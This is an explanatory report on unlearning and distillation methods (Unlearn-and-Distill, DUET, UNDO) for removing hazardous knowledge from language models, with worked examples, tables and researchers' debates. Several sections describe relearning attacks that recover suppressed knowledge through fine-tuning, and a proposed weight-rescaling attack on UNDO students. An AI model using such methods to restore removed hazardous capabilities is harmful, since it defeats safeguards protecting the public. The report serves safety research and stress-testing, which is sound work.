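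The methods still differ in practice. A developer can test an unlearned teacher, repeat the unlearning if it fails, and start the expensive distillation run only once it passes, but can see the effects of a data filter only after training a model on the filtered data. Some capabilities may also come from combinations of documents that each look harmless. A filter that checks documents one at a time would miss these, whereas unlearning can target the capability once someone has observed it.

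The rule is also only approximate. Unlearning may slightly change the teacher's predictions on harmless text or leave traces of the suppressed knowledge in them, and a student can learn from small differences in probability. Filtering out passages before an oracle trains on them avoids this risk, because no model with the knowledge is involved.

### What a fresh start costs

The large saving is in labelling. Training an oracle requires filtering the whole pretraining set, but Unlearn-and-Distill needs labels only for the data used in the short unlearning run. Lee and colleagues put this share at less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the language setting. Under their settings it could reach 0.04%, since a hundred steps of four passages, each up to 2,048 tokens long, could use that share of two billion tokens. A developer could label either amount by hand.

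A classifier trained on the same small set of labels could also sort the rest of the pretraining data automatically. The saving is therefore clearest when compared with perfect filtering, which the oracle represents. Compared with an ordinary automatic filter, the advantage depends on whether the classifier or the unlearned teacher makes fewer mistakes.

In these experiments, Unlearn-and-Distill saved no compute compared with training from scratch. Each student took as many training steps as the original model took in pretraining, and the teacher also had to run on every passage. A training step takes about three times as much compute as running a model of the same size on the same text, so running the teacher adds roughly a third to the student's training compute. Pretraining the original model and then distilling it would therefore take more than twice the compute of pretraining alone.

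The team had expected distillation to take less compute than pretraining, and one member has offered two guesses about why it didn't. They left the temperature at 1, and a different setting might have helped the students learn faster. They may also have undertrained the original models, which would make pretraining's compute look low compared with distillation's. The original language model's loss of 4.94 on English supports the second guess, since it means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of only about 0.7%.

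If undertraining is the reason, distillation would take a smaller share of the compute for a commercial model, because such models are pretrained for far longer. Lee and colleagues deliberately gave each student as many steps as its pretrained counterpart, so these runs don't show how early a developer could have stopped.

For a company that already plans to distil a large model into a fresh small one, the only extra step is the unlearning run. In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Bruce Lee calls this a rare case in which economic incentives and safety align. But the students in these experiments were as large as their teachers, so the results don't directly cover a small student of a large teacher. Companies also don't always start their students from random weights. Mistral's pruned models and Inkling-Small both started from extensively trained weights, and reinitializing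 them would have discarded that training.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of training, which explains the appeal of methods that instead train an existing model to copy a teacher that refuses to answer. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) makes the teacher by giving a pretrained model an instruction, such as to respond as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student is the same pretrained model without the instruction. It is trained to match the teacher's logits for the tokens that the teacher ranks highest, so that it refuses even when the instruction is absent. The forget set for Harry Potter had only 100 questions, and those for hazardous biology and cybersecurity had 200 each. The Harry Potter questions needed no answers.

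Zhong and colleagues report that DUET forgets at least as well as existing methods and does little harm to the model's general usefulness. They also describe the student as robust to attacks through prompts, since an attacker can't delete an instruction that training has built into the weights. This differs from resistance to relearning. The DUET student starts with the knowledge and learns from a few hundred questions to stop showing it. Lee and colleagues' pretrained student relearned quickly even after far more training, so a DUET student probably would too.

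DUET depends on its teacher much as Unlearn-and-Distill does. Its training mixes in 100 general questions and assumes that the instruction doesn't change the teacher's answers to them. If the instruction made the teacher refuse questions about other fantasy novels, the student would learn to refuse those too. Starting from a capable model doesn't protect the student from a teacher that has forgotten too much, because training pushes the student towards the teacher's answers.

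### Larger models and real hazards

The models in these experiments were tiny. Even Google's small Gemma 2 2B was trained on two trillion tokens, a thousand times as many as the language model here was. Random weights contain nothing learned at any size, so if Unlearn-and-Distill works less well for large models, the cause will lie in the teacher. A large teacher's knowledge may be harder to suppress completely, or its outputs may reveal more of what was suppressed.

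The choice of knowledge to remove probably matters more than size. Korean and English use different scripts, so the teacher can easily distinguish the inputs on which it should produce noise. Dangerous biology, however, shares most of its vocabulary and much of its reasoning with ordinary medicine. Arithmetic is slightly closer to the biology case, since a word problem about sharing cookies looks a lot like one about adding marbles. GradDiff was very hard to control in the arithmetic setting, which also produced the one disappointing student. Two settings are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that removal may be harder when hazardous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge.

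Lee and colleagues tested their approach with Gemma 2 2B on a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. But the student in that test started from a damaged copy of the teacher, which takes much less compute than starting from random weights. The results for students with random weights cover only Korean and arithmetic.

All of the attacks on these students used fine-tuning. Researchers generally consider fine-tuning the strongest way to bring back suppressed knowledge, so a student that resists it should also resist most attempts to extract the knowledge with clever prompts. The experiments didn't test this directly.

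The paper also doesn't give the seed for the students' starting weights. It gives a seed of 42 for sampling and shuffling the data, and the same number is a default in the code that adds noise to a model. If the students shared the teacher's seed, they began from the same random weights as the teacher, which might allow subliminal transfer, but they became resistant anyway. If the seeds differed, as "randomly initialized" most naturally suggests, the experiments don't show how a student with the teacher's seed would fare.

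## Knowledge that reaches a student through the teacher's outputs

A student that starts from random weights has no hazardous knowledge, but it can still learn some from the teacher. This may happen even when the distillation text contains no hazardous passages, because the teacher's probabilities on harmless text also depend on what else it has learned.

### A secret in a harmless sentence

Addie Foote, one of Bruce Lee's co-authors, gave an example in the online discussion of their work. A company has data centres at two sites, Y and Z, and the developer wants the student to know only about Z. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions Y but keeps "The company's data centre is in Z", which looks harmless. The teacher has learned about both sites, so just before the word "Z" it also gives Y a high probability, and the student learns about both.

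In a made-up example, 100 place names could come next. The teacher gives Z a probability of 0.60 and Y 0.30, and splits the rest evenly among the other 98. The student has random weights and gives each place 0.01.

| | Z | Y | Each other place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability at the start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Slope if the student copies the teacher | −0.59 | −0.29 | +0.009 |
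| Slope if the student trains on the sentence itself | −0.99 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Training makes tokens with negative slopes more likely, so copying the teacher raises the probability of Y. Ordinary training on the same sentence slightly lowers it. An oracle has no teacher to copy, so it doesn't have this problem.

Applying unlearning to the teacher first helps only if it changes this prediction. Suppose it cuts Y from 0.30 to 0.02 and raises Z to 0.88. The teacher then answers "Z" nearly every time and would probably pass a test of its answers. But Y is still about 20 times as likely as any other wrong place, so a student that matched these probabilities would rank Y second, where anyone who checked would find the secret.

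A location leaks easily because it fits in one or two tokens. A long laboratory procedure would have to leave traces at many points in the text, and the example doesn't show how often that happens.

### Recovering facts the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, measured how much withheld information a student can recover from a teacher's soft labels (its output probabilities). They trained teachers to memorise random labels for random inputs, then trained a student on a teacher's soft labels for some of those inputs and tested it on the rest. Because the labels were random, the student couldn't infer the withheld ones from patterns in the data, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the soft labels.

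In one small example, the inputs were points on a plane, each randomly given one of 20 labels, and the student saw 60% of the points. A student trained on the labels alone got about 6% of the withheld points right, close to chance, while one trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 66% right.

The researchers also tried GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each sequence paired with one of 1,000 random labels.

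| Share of the sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the withheld sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |
| Chance | 0.1% |

Both GPT-2 models started from pretrained weights, so a shared origin might have helped the student. The smaller experiments don't have this complication, and the simplest of them shows why recovery is possible.

One simple kind of teacher multiplies 1,600 input numbers by 1,600 weights, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. It can memorise about 3,100 random answers. Its soft label for an input reveals the exact total, which gives the student one linear equation with the 1,600 weights as unknowns. With 1,600 equations, the student can solve for every weight. If the teacher had memorised 3,000 answers, the student could then calculate the 1,400 it never saw. The student's starting weights make no difference,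 because the equations have only one solution.

A large language model has far too many weights for a student to solve for them this way, and even the GPT-2 students never recovered everything. But in both the simple models and GPT-2, partial recovery began well before full recovery became possible.

Another experiment by Behrens and Zdeborová, on a small network with 100 random classes, comes closest to the choice between filtering the text and changing the teacher. When they removed every example of one class from the student's training data, which resembles deleting hazardous passages, the student still did well on withheld examples of that class. When they instead kept those examples but set the class's probability to zero in the soft labels for all the other examples, accuracy on the class fell sharply, and the other classes barely suffered. This resembles using a teacher that gives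 the hazardous answer no probability anywhere in harmless text.

None of these teachers had gone through unlearning. A student that copied an unlearned teacher perfectly would also copy its failure to answer, so the results are evidence about filtering the text, not unlearning in general. Random labels are also an extreme case, because real facts are connected to one another, which could make them easier or harder to pass on.

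Much of the information in soft labels is also fairly generic. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared a large image classifier's probabilities for wrong answers with the mistakes of smaller classifiers trained without it. Averaged by class, the two had a correlation of about 0.85. For example, otters look like beavers to almost any classifier, and a student could learn that from the images alone. The match was much weaker for the exact probabilities, which is where a secret like site Y would be.

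### Filtering the text in stories and in languages

Lee's team informally tried the filtering approach in two settings and got opposite results. In both, they removed the forget data from the distillation text but did not apply unlearning to the teacher. In the setting that used TinyStories, a collection of very simple short stories for training small models, the student still performed well on the forget data. In the English and Korean setting, the filtering worked.

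According to the team, filtering works when the forget data and the retain data have very different contexts. A Korean word is almost never a likely continuation of an English passage, so the teacher's probabilities on English text reveal little Korean. The contexts in the stories are much more alike. If the forget data were stories about trees, the filtered text might still contain "The bird flew up and sat on the roof". Before the last word, a teacher with knowledge of trees would give "tree" or "branch" a high probability. A student trained on thousands of sentences like this could learn about trees from those probabilities, even if the text never mentioned them.

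In the forum post announcing their paper, Lee and colleagues describe another TinyStories test, this time with an unlearned teacher. They unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled that model into a small student, but a relearning attack still worked on the student.

| Teacher | TinyStories | English and Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the forget data filtered out of the text | Student performed well on the forget data | Filtering was effective |
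| Unlearned model | Student was vulnerable to relearning | Student resisted relearning |

Only the English and Korean result for unlearned teachers comes from the paper. The other three come from brief forum reports that don't include numbers or the quality of the unlearned TinyStories teacher, whose student may have failed because the teacher was poor. Still, both approaches worked where the contexts were easy to separate and had trouble where they overlapped. This pattern is discouraging because dangerous biology is closer to the stories than to the two languages in this respect.

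### Does unlearning the teacher do more than filtering?

The data-centre example comes from an exchange between Foote and Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the earlier study of facts that survive unlearning. Foote argued that filtering the text and then distilling the original model differs from distilling an unlearned model, because the original model's predictions on harmless text can leak the secret. Roger accepted the point in principle but doubted that it mattered in practice for RMU, the method that scrambles a model's internal activity on forget-set text.

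Roger thinks an unlearned teacher does little more than produce noise on text that looks harmful. Where the teacher fails to recognise harmful text, he expects it to leak as much knowledge as the original model would. If so, a developer could get about the same student by training an ordinary classifier on the same few labelled examples, skipping whatever it flags, and distilling the original model on the rest. Roger was only about 60% confident in this.

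Foote agreed that an unlearned teacher probably produces noise on harmful text, but guessed that its small differences from the original model on harmless text also matter. In the data-centre example, this would mean that unlearning lowers the probability of Y even in the sentence about Z. The team had not tested this.

RMU's loss gives some support to Roger. One of its two terms keeps the model's activity on retain-set text close to that of the original model. If the sentence about Z is in the retain set, this term preserves the 0.30 that the teacher gives to Y. The versions of GradDiff and MaxEnt in the language and arithmetic experiments instead used ordinary next-token loss on the retain set, which lowers the probability of Y whenever the correct word is Z. These methods may remove some of the traces that RMU preserves. The RMU student's poor resistance in arithmetic fits this account,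 though it is a single result and Roger said he would have guessed the opposite.

The retain loss may matter as much as the unlearning method. For their tests on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues changed MaxEnt's retain term to a KL divergence from the original model. This does less damage to useful abilities, but it would also preserve traces of the hazardous knowledge in the model's outputs on retain-set text.

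An experiment could settle the disagreement by building a hybrid teacher:

1. Run the original model and the RMU model on the same text, and measure the KL divergence between their predictions at each position.
2. Where the divergence is large, keep the RMU model's predictions. Where it is small, replace them with the original model's.
3. Distil the RMU teacher and the hybrid teacher into two students with the same random starting weights.
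4. Run the same relearning attack on both students.

The two teachers differ only in the small departures that Foote considers important. If their students relearn at the same speed, Roger is right that those departures don't matter, but if the hybrid teacher's student relearns faster, Foote is right. The result would depend on the cut-off between small and large departures, so the experimenter should try several. A third student could learn from the original model on text filtered by a separate classifier, which would test Roger's cheaper recipe directly.

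The experiment should use TinyStories or arithmetic. Even crude filtering worked in English and Korean, so all the students there would probably resist relearning, and the result would provide little evidence for or against either view.

### Full probabilities, top-ranked tokens or sampled text

A developer can also reduce the leak by passing less information to the student. The table continues the data-centre example, where Y is 0.30 for the original teacher and 0.02 for the unlearned one.

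| What the student receives | Original teacher | Unlearned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Y at 0.30 | Y at 0.02 |
| Two top-ranked tokens, rescaled to add up to 1 | Y at 0.33 | Y at 0.02 |
| Top-ranked token only | No trace of Y | No trace of Y |
| Ten sampled answers | 97% chance that Y appears at least once | 18% chance that Y appears at least once |

Keeping only the top-ranked tokens saves storage, because the full set has a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It may also block some leaks. Behrens and Zdeborová found that students recovered less when the smallest entries in the soft labels were set to zero. When the student would otherwise have copied the teacher exactly, removing even one entry out of 100 seriously harmed recovery. But dropping small entries protects only information that is spread across many of them. Site Y is the teacher's second choice,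 so it is removed only if the top token alone is kept.

Any knowledge that leaks through sampled text is visible in that text, so the developer can filter out samples that mention site Y. When the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities, an ordinary text filter can't catch the leak because the training text never mentions Y. Roger suggested that distilling on text generated by a model that refuses to discuss harmful topics would probably make the student more robust, though it would make distillation less efficient.

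But without that filter, sampled text can pass on more of what a teacher has memorised word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same passages, one by distillation and the other, as a baseline, by ordinary fine-tuning. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, could reproduce the next 50 exactly.

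The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline hadn't. When the student learned from the teacher's text instead of its probabilities, it inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages. Each sampled token in the text is the student's whole target, however unsure the teacher was, and this may make exact wording easier to copy.

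The figure of 18 out of 1,955 is not a general leakage rate for hazardous knowledge, because it excludes everything the baseline could memorise by itself. The remaining text is hard for a small model to learn. The test also misses knowledge that the student can paraphrase. The students started from pretrained weights, but comparing them with a baseline that started from the same weights accounts for most of what those weights already held.

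Temperature also had opposite effects in the two studies. Raising it made students memorise less of their training text in Borkar and colleagues' study, but helped students recover withheld labels in Behrens and Zdeborová's. A higher temperature shifts weight from the most likely token to the alternatives. This makes exact copying harder, but it also exposes more of the withheld information, because the alternatives contain traces of it. A developer therefore can't rely on temperature to reduce both kinds of leak together.

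Unlike subliminal transfer, these leaks don't require the teacher's probabilities to look unrelated to the secret. Site Y reaches the student because the teacher naturally predicts it in a sentence about Z.

### Training that bypasses the teacher

Lee and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's probabilities alone, even on Korean text. Mixing in ordinary next-token loss would have undone much of the protection. Kang and Kim did use true labels when they trained their image classifiers, giving them a weight of 0.15 and the teacher's soft labels 0.85.

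Suppose a developer used the same mix on unfiltered Korean text, with a teacher that gives every token the same probability. The student's loss is lowest when its predictions are

q = 0.85u + 0.15r,

where u is the uniform distribution and r is the real distribution of the next token in Korean text. The student can reach this point only by learning r, which amounts to learning Korean. If just one token could come next, the student would give it a probability of about 0.15. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, every other token would get about 0.000003. The student's top choice would be right every time, even though the teacher gave it no help.

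Reducing the weight on the true labels to 0.01 wouldn't change that order. The correct token would still be about 2,600 times as likely as any other. The teacher's uniform predictions would weaken the training signal from the Korean text but not cancel it. The student would probably learn more slowly, and a short run might end before it learned much. A developer who wants some ordinary training can restrict it to passages that a filter has cleared and use only the teacher's probabilities on the rest. The student would then learn directly from any hazardous passage the filter misses.

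A student can also acquire hazardous knowledge after distillation. Lee and colleagues note that developers typically distil a model before post-training, the stage that turns it into a useful assistant. The student then trains on new data that the unlearned teacher does not influence. If some of that data is hazardous, this training amounts to an accidental relearning attack, and even an oracle learns something from such an attack.

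The removed knowledge can also reach the student through the original model, from before unlearning. A developer may still use that model to write practice conversations for the student because it is the most capable one available. Its answers can then include knowledge missing from the unlearned teacher's outputs, so they need the same filtering as any other training text.

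## Students that start from a noised copy of the teacher

A student with random starting weights has to learn everything again, including the English or addition that the developer wants to keep. Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise that takes less compute, in which the student starts from a copy of the unlearned teacher that has been damaged with noise. The more they damaged the copy, the longer distillation took and the better the student resisted relearning the removed knowledge. With the most damage, it resisted about as well as a model trained on filtered data.

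This result is harder to interpret than the one for random weights, which hold no knowledge, because a noised copy may still hold nearly everything the teacher's weights held.

### How UNDO works

The method is called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer unlearns the teacher, makes a damaged copy of it, and then distils the teacher into that copy. The formula for each of the student's starting weights is

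θ = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

- θ_suppressed is the same weight in the unlearned teacher.
- N is a random number, drawn in the way a developer would initialize that weight in a new model.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to shrink the teacher's weight and how much noise to mix in.
- β scales the noise without affecting the shrinking.

Suppose a weight in the teacher is 0.50, the random number is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The student's weight starts at 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.200 + 0.012 = 0.212. Nearly all of the change from 0.50 comes from shrinking the teacher's weight.

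If α is 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, so its distillation loss is already zero and training has nothing to correct. If α and β are both 1, none of the teacher's weights remain, and the method becomes essentially Unlearn-and-Distill. In between, the damage makes the student worse at English or addition, and distillation has to restore that ability.

Lee and colleagues stopped each run when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep or finished one pass through the pretraining data, whichever came first. Their arithmetic teacher got 79.5% of addition and subtraction problems right, so its student could stop at about 75.5%.

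The formula adapts a method called shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams (2019) proposed in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* for models that developers update as new data arrives. They found that continuing to train an old model often gives worse results than starting again. In one test, they trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and it got 51.7% of new images right. A classifier trained on the whole dataset from random weights got 56.2%. Shrinking the old weights and adding a little noise before each new round removed the difference in accuracy, and training was still faster than from scratch.

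*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes the trick as λθ + γθ_init, where θ_init is a fresh set of random weights. UNDO has the same form, with λ = 1 − α and γ = αβ. But the two methods have nearly opposite purposes. Ash and Adams chose shrinking because it preserves what the old model had learned.

### How resistance and cost rise with the damage

Lee and colleagues measured how far UNDO moves a model from the resistance of its unlearned teacher towards that of a model trained on filtered data. Their robustness ratio is

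(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where each P is a model's performance on the removed skill after a relearning attack. Suppose the attack brings the unlearned teacher back to a score of 80, the filtered model to 50 and the UNDO student to 62. The ratio is (62 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.6, so UNDO has closed 60% of the gap. A ratio of 0 means that the student is no more resistant than its teacher, and a ratio of 1 means that it matches the filtered model.

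A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the knowledge is gone. The ratio also depends on how long the attack runs. In a longer attack on the same three models, the scores might be 86, 80 and 84, which would give a ratio of 0.33.

In the main experiment, the team tried 11 values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1, and ran each with five random seeds. The teachers were the MaxEnt models described earlier.

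| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Damage needed for a visible improvement | α of 0.2 | α of about 0.55 |
| Relationship between resistance and compute | Roughly a straight line | Steeper at first |
| Share of the pretraining data needed to repair the student at α = 0.6 | About 35% | About 20% |

Larger values of α made students more resistant in both settings, but those students needed more distillation to recover their useful skills. Lee and colleagues report that, at the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO needs no more labelled data than Unlearn-and-Distill.

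The compute figure is a ratio of training steps, so it omits the compute needed to run the teacher, which adds about a third to each distillation step. If a distillation step and a pretraining step cover the same amount of text, as they did in the arithmetic setting, 60% to 80% of the steps would take about 80% to 107% of the compute. The saving could be small or disappear. In the language setting, the listed batch sizes differ, so the correction is less clear. Neither figure includes the compute already used to pretrain the original model.

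The team then compared UNDO, at an α of 0.6, with other unlearning methods. Two were designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) trains the model toward weights that can change slightly with little effect on its outputs. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal activity on forget-set material. Both lost much of their benefit in longer attacks, while UNDO held up better after 40 steps of relearning and after 500.

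### A test on hazardous biology and cybersecurity

The same team tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B. They measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as biology and cybersecurity. For general knowledge, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

Making a good unlearned teacher was difficult even before adding noise. WMDP's hazardous and harmless texts for unlearning differ in many ways besides how hazardous they are, and the team thought unlearning methods might be relying on those differences. They had another model turn the texts into questions and answers, which made the two sets more alike in form. They then made teachers with MaxEnt and RMU and chose the ones that kept the most general knowledge.

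The team initialized the students with an α of 0.25 and a β of 0, so they shrank every weight to 75% of its value and added no noise. They distilled on 300 million tokens, mostly from educational web pages and Wikipedia. Then they attacked the students in seven ways, varying the mix and format of the fine-tuning text, the length of its passages and the learning rate. Some attacks also shrank and perturbed the weights slightly before fine-tuning, with an α of 0.05. RepNoise was much easier to reverse after this extra damage.

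UNDO made both kinds of teacher more resistant, on biology and on cybersecurity, but its students scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods balanced resistance and general knowledge about as well, so UNDO did not have the clear lead it had in the language and arithmetic settings. It was among the best methods for biology but only competitive for cybersecurity.

Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the Gemma students too little. More damage should have helped, but distillation couldn't repair it:

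| α (with β = 0) | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a score of 25% is no better than guessing. The team used 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma 2 2B's pretraining data. If an α of 0.6 required 35% of the pretraining data, as it did in the language setting, repairing Gemma would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as the team used.

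Undertraining plausibly explains the lost general knowledge, but it is a weaker reason to expect UNDO to regain its lead with more compute. More training could also rebuild some of the hazardous knowledge if the teacher's outputs still contain traces of it. The team also lacked Gemma's original training data, so their text may have covered too little of what the model knew. Distilling the same students on ten times as much text would be a useful first test. If undertraining is the problem, their MMLU scores should rise and they should stay just as hard to attack.

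### What noising destroys

With β at 0, as in the Gemma test, noising can be undone. The student's starting weights are the teacher's weights multiplied by 1 − α, so dividing them by 1 − α gives back the teacher, apart from tiny rounding errors. At an α of 0.6, anyone who had the student before distillation could multiply every weight by 2.5 and recover the teacher, including any knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed.

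With an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, exact recovery is no longer possible, but the student's starting weights still come mostly from the teacher. The formula multiplies the teacher's weights by 0.4 and the noise by 0.06. If the two start out at a similar size, the teacher's part is about 6.7 times as large as the noise and accounts for about 98% of the variation in the student's starting weights.

The noise may be even weaker in some parts of the model. Lee and colleagues drew the noise using Xavier initialization, which gives smaller numbers for larger matrices. In their language model, the largest matrix by far is the table that holds a list of numbers for each of about 256,000 tokens. It has about 82 million weights, most of the model's total, and its noise is less than a tenth as large as the noise in a typical middle layer. Korean words have their own rows in this table, and noising probably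 does little to those rows besides shrinking their values.

The team also varied β directly in the language setting. The table shows the strength of the teacher's signal relative to the noise in each of the 16 combinations, again assuming that weights and noise start at a similar size.

| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 180 | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| α = 0.3 | 47 | 23 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
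| α = 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| α = 0.7 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

Resistance mostly didn't rise clearly from left to right, as it should have if noise had made the students resistant by overwriting their knowledge. Changing α had a much larger effect than changing β, and full-strength noise helped mainly when α was 0.1. At most other settings, weaker noise worked about as well or better. This suggests that most of the resistance comes from shrinking the weights, even though shrinking alone is completely reversible.

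### Why shrinking can still slow an attacker down

The two-weight toy model shows how a reversible change can slow relearning. After unlearning, its weights were (0, 4.9), and an attacker could retrain it quickly because the 4.9 was intact. Shrinking the weights keeps the output at 0 but makes the surviving weight smaller, which can slow retraining.

| Weights before the attack | First slope on a | Time to reach an output of 4.5 |
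|---|---|---|
| Unlearned teacher: (0, 4.9) | −24.5 | 0.09 |
| Shrunk with α = 0.6: (0, 1.96) | −9.8 | 0.34 |
| Shrunk with α = 0.8: (0, 0.98) | −4.9 | 0.51 |
| Student from near-zero weights: (0.05, 0.05) | −0.25 | 0.98 |

At an α of 0.6, relearning takes nearly four times as long, although no information is missing. An attacker could get back to 0.09 by multiplying both weights by 2.5 before training.

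A real student also has to relearn its useful skills, and this may do more lasting damage to the hazardous knowledge. Ash and Adams proved that shrinking the weights of a simple kind of network preserves its top answer but makes it less confident. A language model is more complicated because it uses attention to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one. Each attention score is a product involving two weight matrices, so shrinking both to 40% reduces the scores to roughly 16%. If two words had scores of 4 and 0, their shares of the model's attention would change from about 98% and 2% to about 65% and 35%. Later layers then receive blurred mixtures unlike those they received in training.

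Distillation has to repair this damage on English text, while on Korean text it trains the student only to match the teacher's uniform predictions. As the English repair changes weights that both languages use, nothing in the loss preserves whatever made them useful for Korean. The optimiser also tends to make updates of a similar size whether a weight is large or small, so each update changes a shrunken weight by a larger proportion. More shrinking requires more repair, which would explain why resistance and compute rise together.

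The length of the repair can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained student in the oracle-matching experiment relearned quickly despite its long training. Perhaps its undamaged weights let it keep most of its old machinery for English and switch off the Korean, whereas a shrunken student may have to rebuild machinery that the two languages share. An experimenter could test this by distilling a student with an α of 0.2 for as long as one with an α of 0.8. If the first student were still easier to attack, the initial damage would matter beyond the extra training it causes.

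Earlier work on image classifiers gives some reason to think that most UNDO students stay close to their teachers. Stanton and colleagues' students reached the same low-loss region as their teachers even when only 37.5% of their starting mixture came from the teacher. If the teacher's weights and the noise were of similar size before mixing, the teacher's part of the mixture was only about 0.6 times as large as the noise. In an UNDO student, it is 2.5 times as large even at an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.1. But the classifiers' weights weren't shrunk in the same way, and language models may be more sensitive.

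Cui and Pei added small amounts of noise to the weights of a pretrained language model before distilling GPT-2 into it. The students matched their teacher less well and differed more from one another. Small feed-forward networks barely changed under a similar test. UNDO students may vary less than the language students did, because the language students trained only on the teacher's top answers, which constrain a student less than full probabilities would. Even so, two runs with the same α could produce students that store their knowledge differently, so a developer should attack the student that will ship.

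### Has the student lost the knowledge?

The strongest UNDO students meet this report's definition of removal, at least against the attacks that Lee and colleagues ran. Students at lower settings fall somewhere between suppression and removal.

But the Gemma results show why slow relearning can be misleading. At an α of 0.6 and a β of 0, multiplying the starting weights by 2.5 would have restored the teacher's full general knowledge without any training. Yet the student scored at chance on MMLU after distillation on 300 million tokens, so gradient descent had failed to recover knowledge that was present in the weights. A relearning attack also uses gradient descent, so it could fail in the same way and make hidden knowledge seem gone.

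Distillation changes the weights, so an attacker can't recover the teacher just by rescaling a finished student's weights. Still, rescaling before fine-tuning might make an attack much faster, especially for the Gemma students, which trained very little after the shrinking. None of the seven attacks included this step. Some shrank the weights further, which tests for a different weakness.

This attack would take little work to add. The attacker could multiply the student's weights by several values between 1 and 1/(1 − α), fine-tune each version on forget-set data, and keep the one that relearned fastest. Running the same attack on the filtered model would make the comparison fair, since rescaling can change how fast any model learns. If UNDO students still matched the filtered model, there would be a much stronger case that UNDO removes the knowledge. I would want to see that result before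 relying on UNDO for a model whose weights anyone can download.

A noised copy also shares its origin with the teacher, which might let it pick up hidden signals that an unrelated student would miss.

### Is the compromise worth its cost?

Fabien Roger, who questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill differs much from filtering, found the UNDO results underwhelming. He had hoped for near-perfect resistance with about 1% of pretraining compute, but reaching even 50% on the robustness ratio took around 30%, which he called "brutally expensive".

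The team replied that the exact percentages matter less than the comparison between levels of damage. A large AI company might have faster ways to distil, and one that already plans a distillation run would need only the additional compute. They acknowledged that 30% of the compute is a lot for 50% resistance, but argued that developers previously had no way to choose a point between ordinary unlearning and full retraining.

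Roger doubted that many developers would want such a point. He argued that a run costing half as much as full retraining would not be much cheaper than ordinary distillation from an unlearned teacher, and that it would add risk to an expensive operation while giving less protection. He later acknowledged that a version at about 10% of the full cost would have one good use, as a trial before a developer paid for a full distillation run. If the trial student relearned suspiciously quickly, the developer could improve the teacher first.

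That seems the most practical case for UNDO at present, though it depends on whether a weak result at low α reliably predicts a weak one at high α. In arithmetic, students showed little improvement until α reached about 0.55, so a low-α trial, which takes less compute, could have made a good teacher look useless. A developer would have to compare several teachers at the same α instead of judging one teacher by its absolute result.

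A noised copy of the teacher also takes no less compute to run than the teacher. The team suggested starting from a noised copy of a smaller model instead. But that model would have been pretrained separately, and it might still contain the hazardous knowledge because it had not been through unlearning.

One reader asked whether several rounds of light noise and distillation would work better than a single heavy round. The team had tried this informally, but not thoroughly, and found that distillation was faster for the same gain in resistance when they added all the noise at once.

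### Aiming the noise

UNDO damages every part of the model, including parts unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, and distillation has to repair them all. Roger guessed that more targeted noise could achieve near-perfect resistance with 1% of the compute used for pretraining. The team agreed that this was promising and expected it to work best for narrow knowledge stored in a few places, such as individual facts. A broad ability such as deception draws on many skills and is probably spread across the model, so damaging it would damage much else.

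Later researchers have added noise to chosen weights using other methods. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) selects weights by their influence on the forget set, adds noise to them and then fine-tunes the model. In one comparison, the overlap between the model's answers and the ones it should forget fell to 0.079 when only the selected weights were fine-tuned, without noise. It was 0.084 when all the weights were fine-tuned, and 0.072 when noise was also added to all of them. These differences are small, and the scores don't measure how fast the model would relearn what it forgot.

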